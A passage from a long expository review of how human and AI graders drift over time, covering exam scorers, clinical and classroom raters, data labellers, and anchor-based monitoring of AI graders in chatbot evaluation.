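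With no drift, the paired t-test was accurate only for proportional samples. It raised far too many false alarms under the balanced design and generally too many under the mixed one. The statistics that used last year's second scores averaged false alarm rates of 1.2 to 2.2 percent under every design, well below the usual 5 percent. Versions that squared the separate results before adding them reached 8 to 10 percent in a few conditions, nearly all with 50 responses.

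Donoghue and Sgammato also asked whether the test should treat scores as ranks, since the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. Cliff's d does this by comparing every current score with every earlier one:

d = (pairs where the current score is higher − pairs where it is lower) / all pairs

The best version based on averages detected drift 79 percent of the time, almost the same as the 78 percent for the best version based on d. The simulated score points were evenly spaced, which may have favoured averages, but real scales can be almost as even. *Scalar Analysis of the Test of Written English*, a study of an ETS essay test for learners of English, found the steps on the test's scale surprisingly uniform.

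The detection rates are less reassuring for small drifts. The smallest change in severity that the researchers simulated was half a standard deviation of response quality. On a typical two-point question in the simulation, that lowers an average response's chance of the higher score from 50 to 30 percent. A board would hope to detect smaller changes. Small samples usually missed changes in how well graders distinguished quality when severity stayed the same.

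The sampling problem also affects AI graders. If a developer picks equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring old answers for a new AI grader to rescore, the averages will shift for the same reason.

### Holding the grader fixed instead

A programme can also keep a grader fixed and let the work change. If an automated engine never changes and human scores fall relative to the engine's, the humans have probably become stricter. Every new essay can then serve as a check, and people don't have to rescore anything.

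In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) examined this idea with GRE essays and ETS's e-rater engine. They compared human and engine scores by percentage agreement, correlation and average difference, and checked how the engine's scores related to other information about the test takers. Agreement was similar to that in earlier research, and they concluded that tracking discrepancies between human and engine scores over time helps keep the meaning of the scores consistent.

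However, the gap can also move because the essays change. Suppose e-rater scores international test takers 0.2 points higher than humans do and everyone else the same. If the international share rises from 20 to 50 percent, the average gap grows by 0.06 points, and human graders who haven't changed will look stricter. The GRE's population does shift. *Considerations in Choosing a Reporting Scale* (Golub-Smith and Wendler, 2014) reports that when ETS introduced new verbal and quantitative score scales in 2011, the people taking the test bore little demographic resemblance to the group that had defined the old scale. Tracking the gap separately for each main group would remove this problem, but the gap could still move if people within a group began to write differently.

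The engine may also be a poor reference from the start. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) biased the engine to imitate one trained on a less able group of test takers. ETS was considering e-rater as a check on human scores, with large disagreements sending essays to adjudication. Using the engine this way increased adjudications by 5 to 8 percent, yet more bias made the final writing scores agree better, probably because a biased engine disagrees with the human grader more often and so more essays get another human reading. Judging the engine by the agreement of final scores would therefore have favored the biased version.

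A third option is to use the human graders as the link between sessions. Linacre, Marr and Myford (1996), in *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating*, piloted this on the Test of Written English, whose readers Longford also studied. They used a Rasch model to estimate each reader's severity within and across two administrations. They asked how interchangeable readers were, how well third readings resolved disagreements, and whether the severity estimates could be a first step towards equating scores across topics and readers.

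Equating through readers works only if the readers who worked both times were, as a group, equally severe on both occasions. A check for drift is supposed to test this assumption, and having those readers rescore some essays from the first administration would do so.

### Is it the product or the grader?

Companies that run chatbots often have an AI grader score a continuous stream of answers. If the average score falls, the product may have got worse or the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that has two monitors.

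The main monitor tracks the product's quality. A cheap AI grader scores every answer, and a stronger one scores a sample (30 percent in the main tests). The monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen on any criterion for any topic. Because it treats the stronger grader's scores as correct, it can raise a false alarm about the product if that grader becomes stricter.

The other monitor watches the stronger grader. Before monitoring starts, the programme sets aside anchor items with human scores, which never change. After every few ordinary answers, the current version of the grader scores one anchor picked at random. Li mostly used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five ordinary answers. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap statistic for an anchor is

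g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

A g of 0.5 means the grader matched the human score, and a lower value means it was stricter. The baseline q₀ is the original grader's average g across all anchors. A grader that was slightly lenient from the start therefore triggers no alarm as long as it stays equally lenient.

The monitor accumulates evidence like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the grader has become stricter. Each rescored anchor multiplies the gambler's money by

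1 + λ(q₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. The program chooses λ using only earlier anchors, and caps it so that the gambler can never go into debt. A matching bet with the sign reversed grows if the grader becomes more lenient.

Suppose the original grader scored 0.04 above the humans on average, so that q₀ is 0.52, and keep λ at 1.5 for simplicity:

| Anchor | Human score | Grader's score | g | Multiplier | Money afterwards |
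|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.218 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.030 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.843 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.405 | 1.48 |

The third anchor, which the grader scored generously, cancels most of the gambler's earlier winnings. If the grader hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, whatever the size of the bet. A gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 units. Five criteria and two directions make ten bets, so setting the alarm at 100 units keeps the total false-alarm risk to at most 10 percent. This holds however often anyone looks at the results and whenever they decide to stop.

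The money grows slowly when the change is small. If the grader becomes 0.10 stricter, g falls by 0.05 on average and the average multiplier is 1.075. Reaching 100 units then typically takes at least 64 anchors. With one anchor for every five ordinary answers, that means at least 320 ordinary answers.

### Three verdicts and a race

The two monitors can both raise an alarm, so Li adds a guard window, a number of answers to wait after the main alarm before blaming the product. There are three possible verdicts:

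- "None" means that neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor monitor has raised an alarm, either on its own, before the main alarm, or within the guard window after it.
- "System" means that the main monitor has raised an alarm and the anchor monitor has stayed quiet through the guard window.

The wait is necessary because a stricter grader affects both monitors, and the main one may react first. In a test with a simulated drop of 0.25 in the grader's scores, Li used 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 answers. The verdict wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five answers, this never happened. A more sensitive main monitor makes such mistakes more likely, because it reacts sooner to the changed grader. A programme that makes its main monitor more sensitive may therefore need to rescore anchors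 more often.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on two public collections with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), using 1,498 items from each. Each run was a stream of 1,200 answers in which the grader changed after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but used a prompt to be strict and choose the lower score when in doubt. All results in the table use 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five answers. Those for the stricter prompt also use a guard window of 300 answers.

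| Change | Assistant answers | Median delay | Summaries | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, detected | 60 of 60 runs | 498 answers | 50 of 60 runs | 555 answers |
| Stricter prompt, blamed on the grader | 110 of 120 runs | 370 answers | 120 of 120 runs | 205 answers |

The stricter prompt lowered scores more on the summaries, which explains why the method detected it sooner there. On the assistant answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 runs with a guard window of 50, 18 with a window of 150, and 10 with a window of 300.

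All the runs replay the same two changes on the same items in different random orders, so 60 out of 60 means only that the method reliably detects this particular change of model, not that it detects nearly all changes. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, and the new model raised most scores, so the monitor was unlikely to attribute that change to the product. The stricter prompt is therefore a better test of whether the method can distinguish a changed grader from a changed product.

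In half of the 120 stricter-prompt runs, the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict for these runs, reasoning that nobody should trust the main monitor until the grader is sound again. That is reasonable, but in 53 of those 60 runs the verdict would have revealed the changed grader and not the worse product. When only the product became worse, the method identified this in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the grader in 2.

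As an alternative, Li also tried a z-test that compares the average gap in a moving window of recent anchors with the baseline. Li calls this the industry's usual practice but doesn't support that with a survey. Run after every anchor at a 5 percent significance level, the test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67 percent of unchanged streams of summaries. The 5 percent risk applies to a single test, and repeating the test raises the overall risk. Twenty independent tests would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A stream of 1,200 answers includes 240 tests, though they aren't independent because neighbouring windows overlap heavily.

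The z-test was faster when the grader did change, with a median delay of 138 answers for the stricter prompt compared with 370. But in 16 of 60 runs it raised an alarm before the change. An older method, Page–Hinkley, adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Li set using 60 unchanged streams. With that threshold, it had few false alarms (8 percent) but detected the new model in only 8 percent of runs on assistant answers.

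In the same comparison, the betting method detected the new model in 97 percent of runs. The "60 of 60" probably includes two false alarms that came before the model changed, because the method raises a false alarm in about 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

The 10 percent limit on false alarms also depends on an exact baseline. Li's simulations replay stored scores, so an unchanged grader gives each anchor the same score every time. A live grader's scores vary, as Yagubyan's repeated gradings showed, so a baseline from one scoring of each anchor will be slightly off. That error would register as a small permanent drift and, if the monitor ran long enough, would trigger an alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the error and adds little work.

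Running costs are higher. With the 300-answer guard window, the whole system cost about 70 percent as much as having the stronger grader score every answer. A version that cost 21 percent as much missed most of the declines in product quality. Rescoring one old response for every five new ones would hardly be practical for human graders, who, unlike the AI grader, would start to recognise the anchors.

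### Changes that anchors miss

Apart from chance, only a change in the grader can move the anchor scores. But a grader can change and still score the anchors as before.

This can happen when anchors leak. Both of Li's collections are public, and HelpSteer2 exists to train reward models, so a later AI grader may have learned its human ratings. Suppose a new version is 0.10 stricter on ordinary work but reproduces the human scores on half of the anchors. If the old version matched the humans on average, the anchors will show a shift of only 0.05, and detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many rescorings. If the new version has learned all of the ratings, the anchors may show no shift. A programme is safer if it writes and rates its own anchors and never publishes them. But if it uses a hosted grader, it sends the provider every anchor it rescores, so the provider's rules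 on keeping customers' data and training on it still matter.

Anchors can also stop resembling current work. If a new grader is stricter only about long answers, and the anchors were collected when answers were short, the main monitor raises an alarm but the anchor monitor does not. The verdict is then wrongly "system", and a longer guard window won't correct it. Zhang and Yang's anchors understated the shift between two GPT versions for a similar reason. Li's anchor monitor also pools all topics, so it takes longer to detect a change that affects only one topic, such as code.

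Old anchors cause a different error. If experts have changed their view of what makes a good answer, the old human scores are out of date, and a programme that updates its grader to match the new view will see an alarm for a change it wanted. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors to the current standard and setting a new baseline. However, each new baseline includes any drift that was too small to trigger an alarm, and this drift can add up over several refreshes. An examination board has the same problem if it only rescores the previous year's responses. Keeping some of the earliest items, with their original baseline, would reveal the accumulated change as long as the standard behind those items still applies.

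Detection also doesn't restore accuracy. Because the anchor monitor compares the grader with its own past, it can raise an alarm even when a new version moves closer to the human scores. The programme has to check the human scores to learn whether the change was an improvement, and then choose between regrading, adjusting scores and going back to the old version. At the median delay of 498 answers, the changed grader would already have scored about 150 ordinary answers, and those scores stay wrong until someone corrects them.

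## Long-run records of examiners and clinical raters

Examination boards and companies that train clinical raters have recalibrated graders for decades. Their records show how much graders still drift over months or years of real work, but not how much they would have drifted without recalibration, because programmes don't exempt some graders for comparison.

A small drift that remains despite recalibration is hard to interpret. If a pool's exact agreement with its seeded items falls by one percentage point over a season, it might have fallen by ten points without recalibration, or by the same one point. Dismissals can also hide drift. If 100 graders start with an average agreement of 75 percent and all get two points worse, the average falls to 73. If the programme then dismisses the ten least accurate, who average 55 percent, the other 90 average 75 percent, even though each of them has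 become less accurate.

The most informative records are those in which the routine varied, for instance because some graders took long breaks and others didn't.

### Within one scoring season

The largest record comes from English tests that about 1.7 million American pupils took in spring 2017. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 graders gave to seeded items, or about 485 per grader. The responses were short pieces of writing and research, scored from 0 to 2. To qualify, graders had two attempts to match the reference score on seven of ten responses. Seeded items then made up 5 percent of the responses scored, and a second grader independently scored 15 percent. Supervisors used both checks to decide whose work to reread.

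Scores were 0.16 points away from the reference on average, and this error did not grow. Palermo estimated a change of less than 0.001 points a day, and both ends of the 95 percent interval round to zero at three decimal places. Over 30 days, the pool's average error could therefore have grown by at most about 0.015 points, or one extra one-point error in every 67 responses.

Individual graders were less steady. Palermo's model fitted the data much better when it allowed each grader a separate trend, and graders' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Some of that daily variation must be chance. If a grader scores 15 seeded items in a day, the average error on those items will typically differ from the grader's true average by about 0.10 points.

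The responses themselves mattered far more than who graded them. Differences between responses accounted for 22 percent of the variation in errors, compared with 3 percent for differences between graders. Most of the rest was unexplained. This makes a short calibration set a poor way to compare graders. The variance between graders was 0.004 and the unexplained variance was 0.100, so if everyone scores the same ten anchor items, the share of the variation in their average errors that reflects real differences between them is

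0.004 / (0.004 + 0.100/10) = 0.29

With seeded items, each grader sees different responses, which adds the response variance of 0.031. But over 485 items, the share is still much higher:

0.004 / (0.004 + 0.131/485) = 0.94

These graders had all qualified already, so they were more alike than applicants would be. A ten-item set would distinguish applicants better.

Palermo also looked for grader characteristics that predict accuracy. Experience, education and being a current teacher made no difference. Graders who passed the qualifying test but missed a reference score by two points along the way were later 0.02 points less accurate. Evening-shift graders were 0.012 points less accurate than day-shift graders. Both effects are tiny, but the first supports treating a two-point miss during qualifying as a warning.

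Palermo's measure doesn't include the direction of errors, so it can stay the same when severity changes. Suppose 16 scores in every 100 are one point off, half too high and half too low. If all 16 later become too low, the average score falls by 0.16 points, but the average size of the error is the same.

*The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Congdon and McQueen, 2000) examines 16 graders who scored writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days and, at the end, rescored work from the first day. Ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. The pool's average severity could still have been steady, because shifts in opposite directions offset each other. But a board can't estimate each grader's severity once and use that figure for the whole session.

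Myford and Wolfe found changes in individual Advanced Placement graders' accuracy and use of the scale. A pool's average could also hide these changes.

### Breaks from scoring

GRE graders return to scoring after gaps of different lengths. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) used this variation to study forgetting. They modelled the chance of an accurate score using days since the grader's previous session, consecutive days worked, and time spent on each response. Operational scoring was less accurate after longer gaps. Accuracy declined in the same way in later data from GRE and TOEFL essays, on both seeded items and the calibration samples that graders complete before a session.

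The decline on seeded items matters more, because graders reach those items only after working through the calibration samples. Calibration evidently doesn't restore everything a grader loses during a break. The full loss is probably larger than the seeded items show, since a programme that turns away graders who fail calibration excludes those who have forgotten most.

These are observational data, so forgetting may not be the only cause. Graders who take long breaks may be less committed or have demanding jobs elsewhere. A model that compares each grader's accuracy with their usual level accounts for lasting differences like these, but not temporary ones. For example, a grader who was ill for two weeks might still be tired on returning.

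Graders can also lose accuracy without drifting, since someone who half-remembers a rubric may become erratic but no harsher or more lenient. Rereading the rubric and the sample responses might then be enough to restore accuracy.

### A model of forgetting

In *Computational Cognitive Modeling of Human Calibration and Validity Response Scoring* (2021), Walsh, Arslan and Finn treated grading as a skill that improves with practice and fades with time. They tested a general model of learning, the Predictive Performance Equation, on more than 23,000 GRE scoring sessions and found support for it. In outline, the equation has two steps:

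M = Nᶜ × T⁻ᵈ

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − M)/s))

M is the current strength of the skill, N is the amount of practice so far, and T is the time since that practice. The constant c controls how quickly practice builds the skill, and d controls how quickly it fades. The other two constants, τ and s, convert the strength of the skill into the chance of a correct score. T is really an average over all past sessions, with recent ones counting most, but the next table simplifies it to the number of days since the last session. The values are invented (c = 0.1, d = 0.08, τ = 0.4, s = 0.8):

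| Days since last session | Accuracy after 10 sessions | Accuracy after 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 72% | 79% |
| 14 | 68% | 75% |
| 30 | 67% | 73% |
| 90 | 65% | 71% |

Forgetting is fast at first and then slows. The newer grader loses about as much accuracy between days 1 and 3 as between days 30 and 90.

A programme could schedule recalibration by setting a minimum accuracy and using the model to predict when each grader will fall to it. With a minimum of 70 percent, the grader with 10 sessions would need recalibration after a week away, while the grader with 100 sessions could stay away for about four months. A single schedule for everyone would recalibrate the first grader too late or waste the second grader's time. Walsh and colleagues suggest using a model of this kind to personalise graders' training. A trial would still have to show that such schedules keep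 scores accurate, because a model that fits past sessions well can still predict an individual's next one poorly.

The full equation also accounts for the spacing of past practice. Skills fade more slowly when people practise at intervals, so ten training days spread over two months should have a longer-lasting effect than ten in a row. Training everyone intensively just before the season may therefore cause graders to forget fastest.

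In the model, practice always improves accuracy. This limitation matters particularly for drift, because the model has no term for a grader who practises the wrong standard and gets better at applying it.

### Ten years and more of examinations

Practice seems to shift graders' standards slightly. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (2024), followed 104 graders of a national speaking test in Finnish as a second language from 2009 to 2019. The graders assessed 59,899 candidates in 45 sessions, about four a year. They became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and how much more depended on the kind of experience.

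If this trend is general, a pool that keeps its graders will slowly become more lenient, while one with high turnover will not. Comparing experienced and new graders in the same session can show part of this change, but not a shift that affects everyone, including newcomers who learn the standard from experienced colleagues. Detecting that shift would require rescoring old recordings.

Graders who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent, which agrees with the GRE findings even though these breaks lasted months and the graders scored speech instead of essays. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou describe skipping a session as disconnecting from the community of graders, which suggests a different mechanism from forgetting. If colleagues have become more lenient during someone's absence, that person may remember the old standard perfectly well and still seem harsh by comparison.

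Other graders changed so much from year to year that past records were of limited use. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual graders' severity and consistency were both unstable, which made them difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. Past data also became less useful as the group's membership changed.

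This limits what a board can do with last year's estimates. Suppose graders' severity errors have the same variance, D², every year, and r is the correlation between a grader's severity in one year and in the next. If the board subtracts last year's error from this year's scores, the remaining variance is

2D²(1 − r)

Subtracting all of last year's error from a rater's current scores reduces the error variance, D², only if the correlation between the two years' errors, r, is above 0.5. If r is 0.3, this correction would increase the typical error by 18 percent. Subtracting only the fraction r of last year's error leaves a variance of D²(1 − r²), which is never more than D², but if r is 0.3, it reduces the typical error by only 5 percent. A few dozen anchor items from the current session would help more.

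These results are consistent with Longford's finding that readers varied by similar amounts from one administration to the next. The overall spread of severity can stay the same while individual graders become more or less severe relative to one another. A board can then reuse the spread to decide how far to trust a new severity estimate, but it can't reuse each grader's old estimate.

In *Rater Characteristics and Rater Bias*, Lumley and McNamara (1995) compared graders of a speaking test for health professionals at two training sessions 18 months apart and at a later live examination. The graders differed substantially in severity despite the training, and their severity changed between occasions. Lumley and McNamara similarly concluded that the effects of training may not last long, and added that boards should estimate severity again each time the test is given.

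### Classroom observers

When observers rate teaching over a school year, both the teachers and the observers can change. To separate these changes, researchers need lessons from the same period to be scored at different times, or by observers who are at different points in their scoring work.

In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) used two years of ratings of 458 middle school teachers to estimate separate trends in the average quality of teaching, the average severity of observers, and the severity of each observer. Teaching quality changed little. Observers' severity drifted a great deal in their first days of scoring and kept drifting for nearly two years, and the differences between observers grew as the study went on.

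A principal who saw the ratings rise over the year could easily credit a new training scheme for teachers, even though most of the change came from the observers. The risk is greatest in the first weeks, when observers drift fastest and a school is likely to collect its baseline.

Drift was a modest source of error overall, contributing less to the variation in scores than lasting differences between observers and their errors on particular lessons. For a single teacher's rating, having several observers therefore matters more than correcting for the date. Correcting for the date matters more when comparing group averages between autumn and spring, because averaging over hundreds of teachers removes much of the random error but none of the drift that observers share.

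Routine calibration doesn't remove every such influence. Across about 5,000 videotaped interactions in fifth- and sixth-grade classrooms, observers who had been through professional training, certification tests and regular calibration meetings still gave more favourable ratings when they were in a better mood. A good lesson may improve both an observer's mood and the rating, so the link doesn't prove bias. But if mood does affect scores, it would help explain why graders vary from day to day without a lasting trend, and an occasional recalibration session would do little to correct it.

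### Depression ratings after a year

The main outcome in antidepressant trials is often a clinician's rating of each patient on the Hamilton Depression Scale (HAM-D). The usual version has 17 items on symptoms such as low mood and insomnia. In *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*, Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011) compared ratings of videotaped interviews made after initial training with ratings made 12 months later. The initial group had 167 raters.

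| | After training | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, all raters | 0.752 | 0.730 |
| Concordance with expert ratings | 99.3% | 87% |

More individual raters also had correlations below 0.65, which Rothman and colleagues class as poor to fair. Their conference abstract doesn't mention whether the raters had refresher training during the year, so the figures could describe a year without recalibration or the drift that remained despite it.

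Less reliable ratings increase the number of patients a trial needs. That number is proportional to the variance of the scores, and unreliable rating adds to the variance:

V(observed) = V(true) / ICC

The number of patients needed is therefore proportional to 1/ICC. Suppose a trial needs 300 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect when the ICC is 0.752:

| Actual ICC | Patients needed | Chance of detecting the effect with 300 patients |
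|---|---|---|
| 0.752 | 300 | 80% |
| 0.730 | 309 | 79% |
| 0.65 | 347 | 74% |

Rothman and colleagues warn that trial planners usually assume the ICC stays constant. By this calculation, the fall in ICC they observed would make little difference, but a trial with many raters at an ICC of 0.65 would have a real problem. The calculation is rough because two interviews are too few to show how much patients vary, so the ICC probably reflects agreement across the scale's items instead.

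The fall in concordance looks far more serious than the fall in the ICC. The share of ratings that disagreed with the experts rose nearly 19-fold, from 0.7 to 13 percent. The two measures may have fallen so differently partly because the ICC for the whole group seems to measure how well raters agreed with each other, whereas concordance measures how well they agreed with experts.

Rothman and colleagues don't define concordance, but an example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose a rater is concordant if the total score for an interview is within three points of the experts' score, and that raters' errors follow a normal distribution. A concordance of 99.3 percent then means that errors have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. There are two simple ways for concordance to fall to 87 percent:

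- Every rater becomes more erratic. The standard deviation would have to rise to about 2.0 points, which would more than triple the error variance. The ICC would then fall from 0.752 to about 0.49.
- Every rater moves 1.75 points in the same direction. Raters would still agree with each other as well as before, so the ICC would stay at 0.752.

The observed ICC of 0.730 is much closer to the second result, so a shared shift, like that of graders C and D in the earlier example, would explain most of the pattern. Rothman and colleagues instead conclude that only a limited part of the group drifted. Their conclusion fits the small fall in the ICC, but the large fall in concordance is then harder to explain unless many other raters also moved a little in the same direction.

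The choice of interviews could also explain some of the difference. If the second session used different recordings that were harder to rate, concordance would fall even if the raters had not drifted. If the patients' symptoms also varied more widely, the ICC would stay high even though the errors had grown. Using the same recordings would avoid both problems, though some raters might remember them after a year.

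A shared shift does less harm to a trial than the concordance figures might suggest. When patients on the drug and on the placebo see the same raters over the same period, both groups' averages move by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. But many trials also report how many patients recovered, meaning that their scores fell below a cut-off, and that comparison does change. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10, the cut-off is 30, and raters become four points harsher, so that patients look more ill:

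| | Average on treatment | Average on placebo | Recovered on treatment | Recovered on placebo | Difference in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 30 | 36 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| After the shift | 34 | 40 | 34% | 16% | 19 points |

The average benefit is six points both times, but the treatment now seems to help fewer people recover. The problem is worse in studies without a comparison group, because a change in the raters looks the same as a change in the patients.

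### How often clinical studies recalibrate

*The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning* (Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues, 2025) describes reliability checks at two American clinics for early psychosis. Raters first trained on written and videotaped cases until their reliability was adequate. They repeated the exercise after every 20 new patients at each site, and the two sites met once a year to reduce drift between them. Staff also held weekly calls to discuss when each new patient's psychosis had begun, and returned to ambiguous cases after a month.

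The clinics repeated the exercise every 20 new patients, but they analysed only 246 patients from five years of admissions. If those were all the new patients, and the sites recruited equally, each site repeated the exercise about once every ten months. Rothman and colleagues found a large fall in agreement with experts over a similar interval.

Recalibrating after every 20 patients also ties the schedule to workload, although forgetting depends on time. A clinic that recruits 40 patients a year would check its raters every six months, while one that recruits ten would check them every two years. Under the forgetting model, the clinic with fewer patients needs more frequent checks because its raters get less practice. Follow-up visits would give them some practice, but a rule such as "every 20 patients or every three months, whichever comes first" would be safer.

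Trials can also last much longer than the year that Rothman and colleagues studied. In *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, Peters, Hardy and colleagues (2022) planned assessments before treatment and at 4, 9 and 24 months, so a patient's first and last ratings are two years apart. If the trial recruits over several years, its raters have to keep the same standard for even longer.

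### Three working days and twelve months

These records are compatible with the GRE experiment in which Wendler and colleagues found that daily calibration may be unnecessary. That experiment covered days, while the largest losses in these records built up over months. If concordance on the Hamilton scale fell steadily from 99.3 to 87 percent over a year, it would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points in any three days, too little to detect in an experiment with 46 graders and a margin of error of about three points. Neither the records nor the experiment gives a programme much guidance about intervals of two to eight weeks.

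The graders in the GRE experiment also kept scoring on the days when they didn't calibrate. Under the forgetting model, scoring is practice, so their skill had little time to fade. The graders whom Finn and colleagues studied lost accuracy after days without scoring. A grader who calibrates on Monday and scores five days a week should therefore lose less skill than one who calibrates on Monday and then doesn't score until the next session.

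Graders who work continuously stay familiar with the rubric, but their standards can still shift. The classroom observers kept scoring for nearly two years, and their scores grew further apart. The Finnish examiners became more lenient as they gained experience. A rule that requires recalibration only after a break would never apply to graders like these, even though their standards were changing.

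These two problems need different schedules. When a grader returns from a break, recalibration should depend on how long they were away and how experienced they are. Graders who score continuously can be checked less often, but the check has to compare their scores on old anchor items with reference scores from outside the current group.

Such a check can detect slow drift sooner in a pool of graders than in a single grader, provided the graders drift together. Suppose exact agreement starts at 85 percent and falls by one percentage point a month. If one grader scores 485 seeded items a month, as many as Palermo's graders scored on average in a season, the difference between two monthly results has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the drift would typically take four or five months to detect. For a pool of 100 such graders, with enough different items, the margin is about half a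 point, so the same drift would be visible within a month if they all shared it. If half of them became harsher and half more lenient, the pool's average score would stay the same, and the change would show only in its accuracy.

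## Repeated labelling studies of AI training and test data

People who label data for AI systems often work on short projects with no settled standard. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contrasts them with the large pools of trained, long-serving graders at testing companies. A harsh grader hardly affects the results in a pool of a thousand examiners but can shift every average in a group of five labellers.

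For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), nine people learned to mark persuasive techniques in articles. After each round, they discussed their differences and the researchers refined the guidelines, until agreement was satisfactory. This is reasonable during training, but a team that continues until agreement is high will reach high agreement even if everyone has settled on the same odd interpretation of the guidelines. If the guidelines change after the main labelling has begun, the early labels follow a different standard from the later ones.

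Replacing one member of a small group of labellers can sharply reduce agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced labellers agreed on whether items were stigmatising 62 percent of the time. In the next round a newcomer joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39 percent. The newcomer marked 67 percent of items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30 and 25 percent. Retraining the newcomer to match the others could be a mistake, because people disagree about what counts as stigma and the other two may share a habit of overlooking it.

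Some projects check labellers with questions that have undisputed answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers compared pairs of AI responses, and in a few pairs the two responses were identical. A labeller who spots these pairs is paying attention, but may still judge the others by an unusual standard. Beyond such checks, most teams rely on agreement between labellers, according to the interviews in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). Very few interviewees measured whether a labeller gives the same item the same label twice.

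### How often labellers contradict themselves

Researchers rarely report whether labellers give the same answers when they label the same items again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that did. They then ran their own test on four tasks, each with 50 items from existing data sets. Of the 30 crowdworkers who began, 16 labelled everything twice, two weeks apart.

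| Task | Agreement between labellers | Agreement with own earlier label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 points |

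On average, labellers contradicted themselves on about one item in four. With two possible labels, a labeller who picks their usual label for an item about 85 percent of the time would contradict themselves at that rate. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary data, because the researchers chose items on which the original labellers had disagreed.

Preferences between chatbot answers can be at least as unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences. This is sensible, but the 15-point difference is weak evidence that strong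 preferences are more stable, because its margin of error is about 22 points.

Labellers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were much more consistent. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Labellers are clearly more consistent on some tasks than on others, although an average change in points isn't directly comparable with a percentage of changed choices.

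Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that varied the time before labellers labelled the same items again. In a 2010 study by Li and colleagues, labellers matched words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval increased from one week to two weeks to a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the same in 2017 for intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Part of the decline may come from labellers forgetting their first answers, which would make them look less consistent even if their standards had stayed the same.

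None of these rates measures drift, because they don't include the direction of the changes.

### Whole campaigns repeated

A developer who pools many labels may not need each labeller to be consistent. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, examined nine data sets for which researchers had run the whole labelling campaign three to five times. They separated agreement within a campaign, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from the stability of the pooled labels between campaigns:

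| Task | Campaigns | Alpha within a campaign | Stability between campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of concepts to news videos (five data sets) | 3, at least three months apart | 0.25–0.44 | Rank correlation 0.85–0.91 |
| Emotions in videos of faces | 4, with labellers from different places | 0.13–0.50 | Mostly weak correlations |
| Problems described in product reviews | 5, a week apart | 0.20–0.41 | Majority labels related |
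| Type of information in crisis tweets | 5, a week apart | 0.59–0.72 | Majority labels related |
| Similarity of word pairs | 3, the first about 20 years before the others | 0.50–0.59 | 0.84–0.87 over 20 years, 0.95 between the later two |

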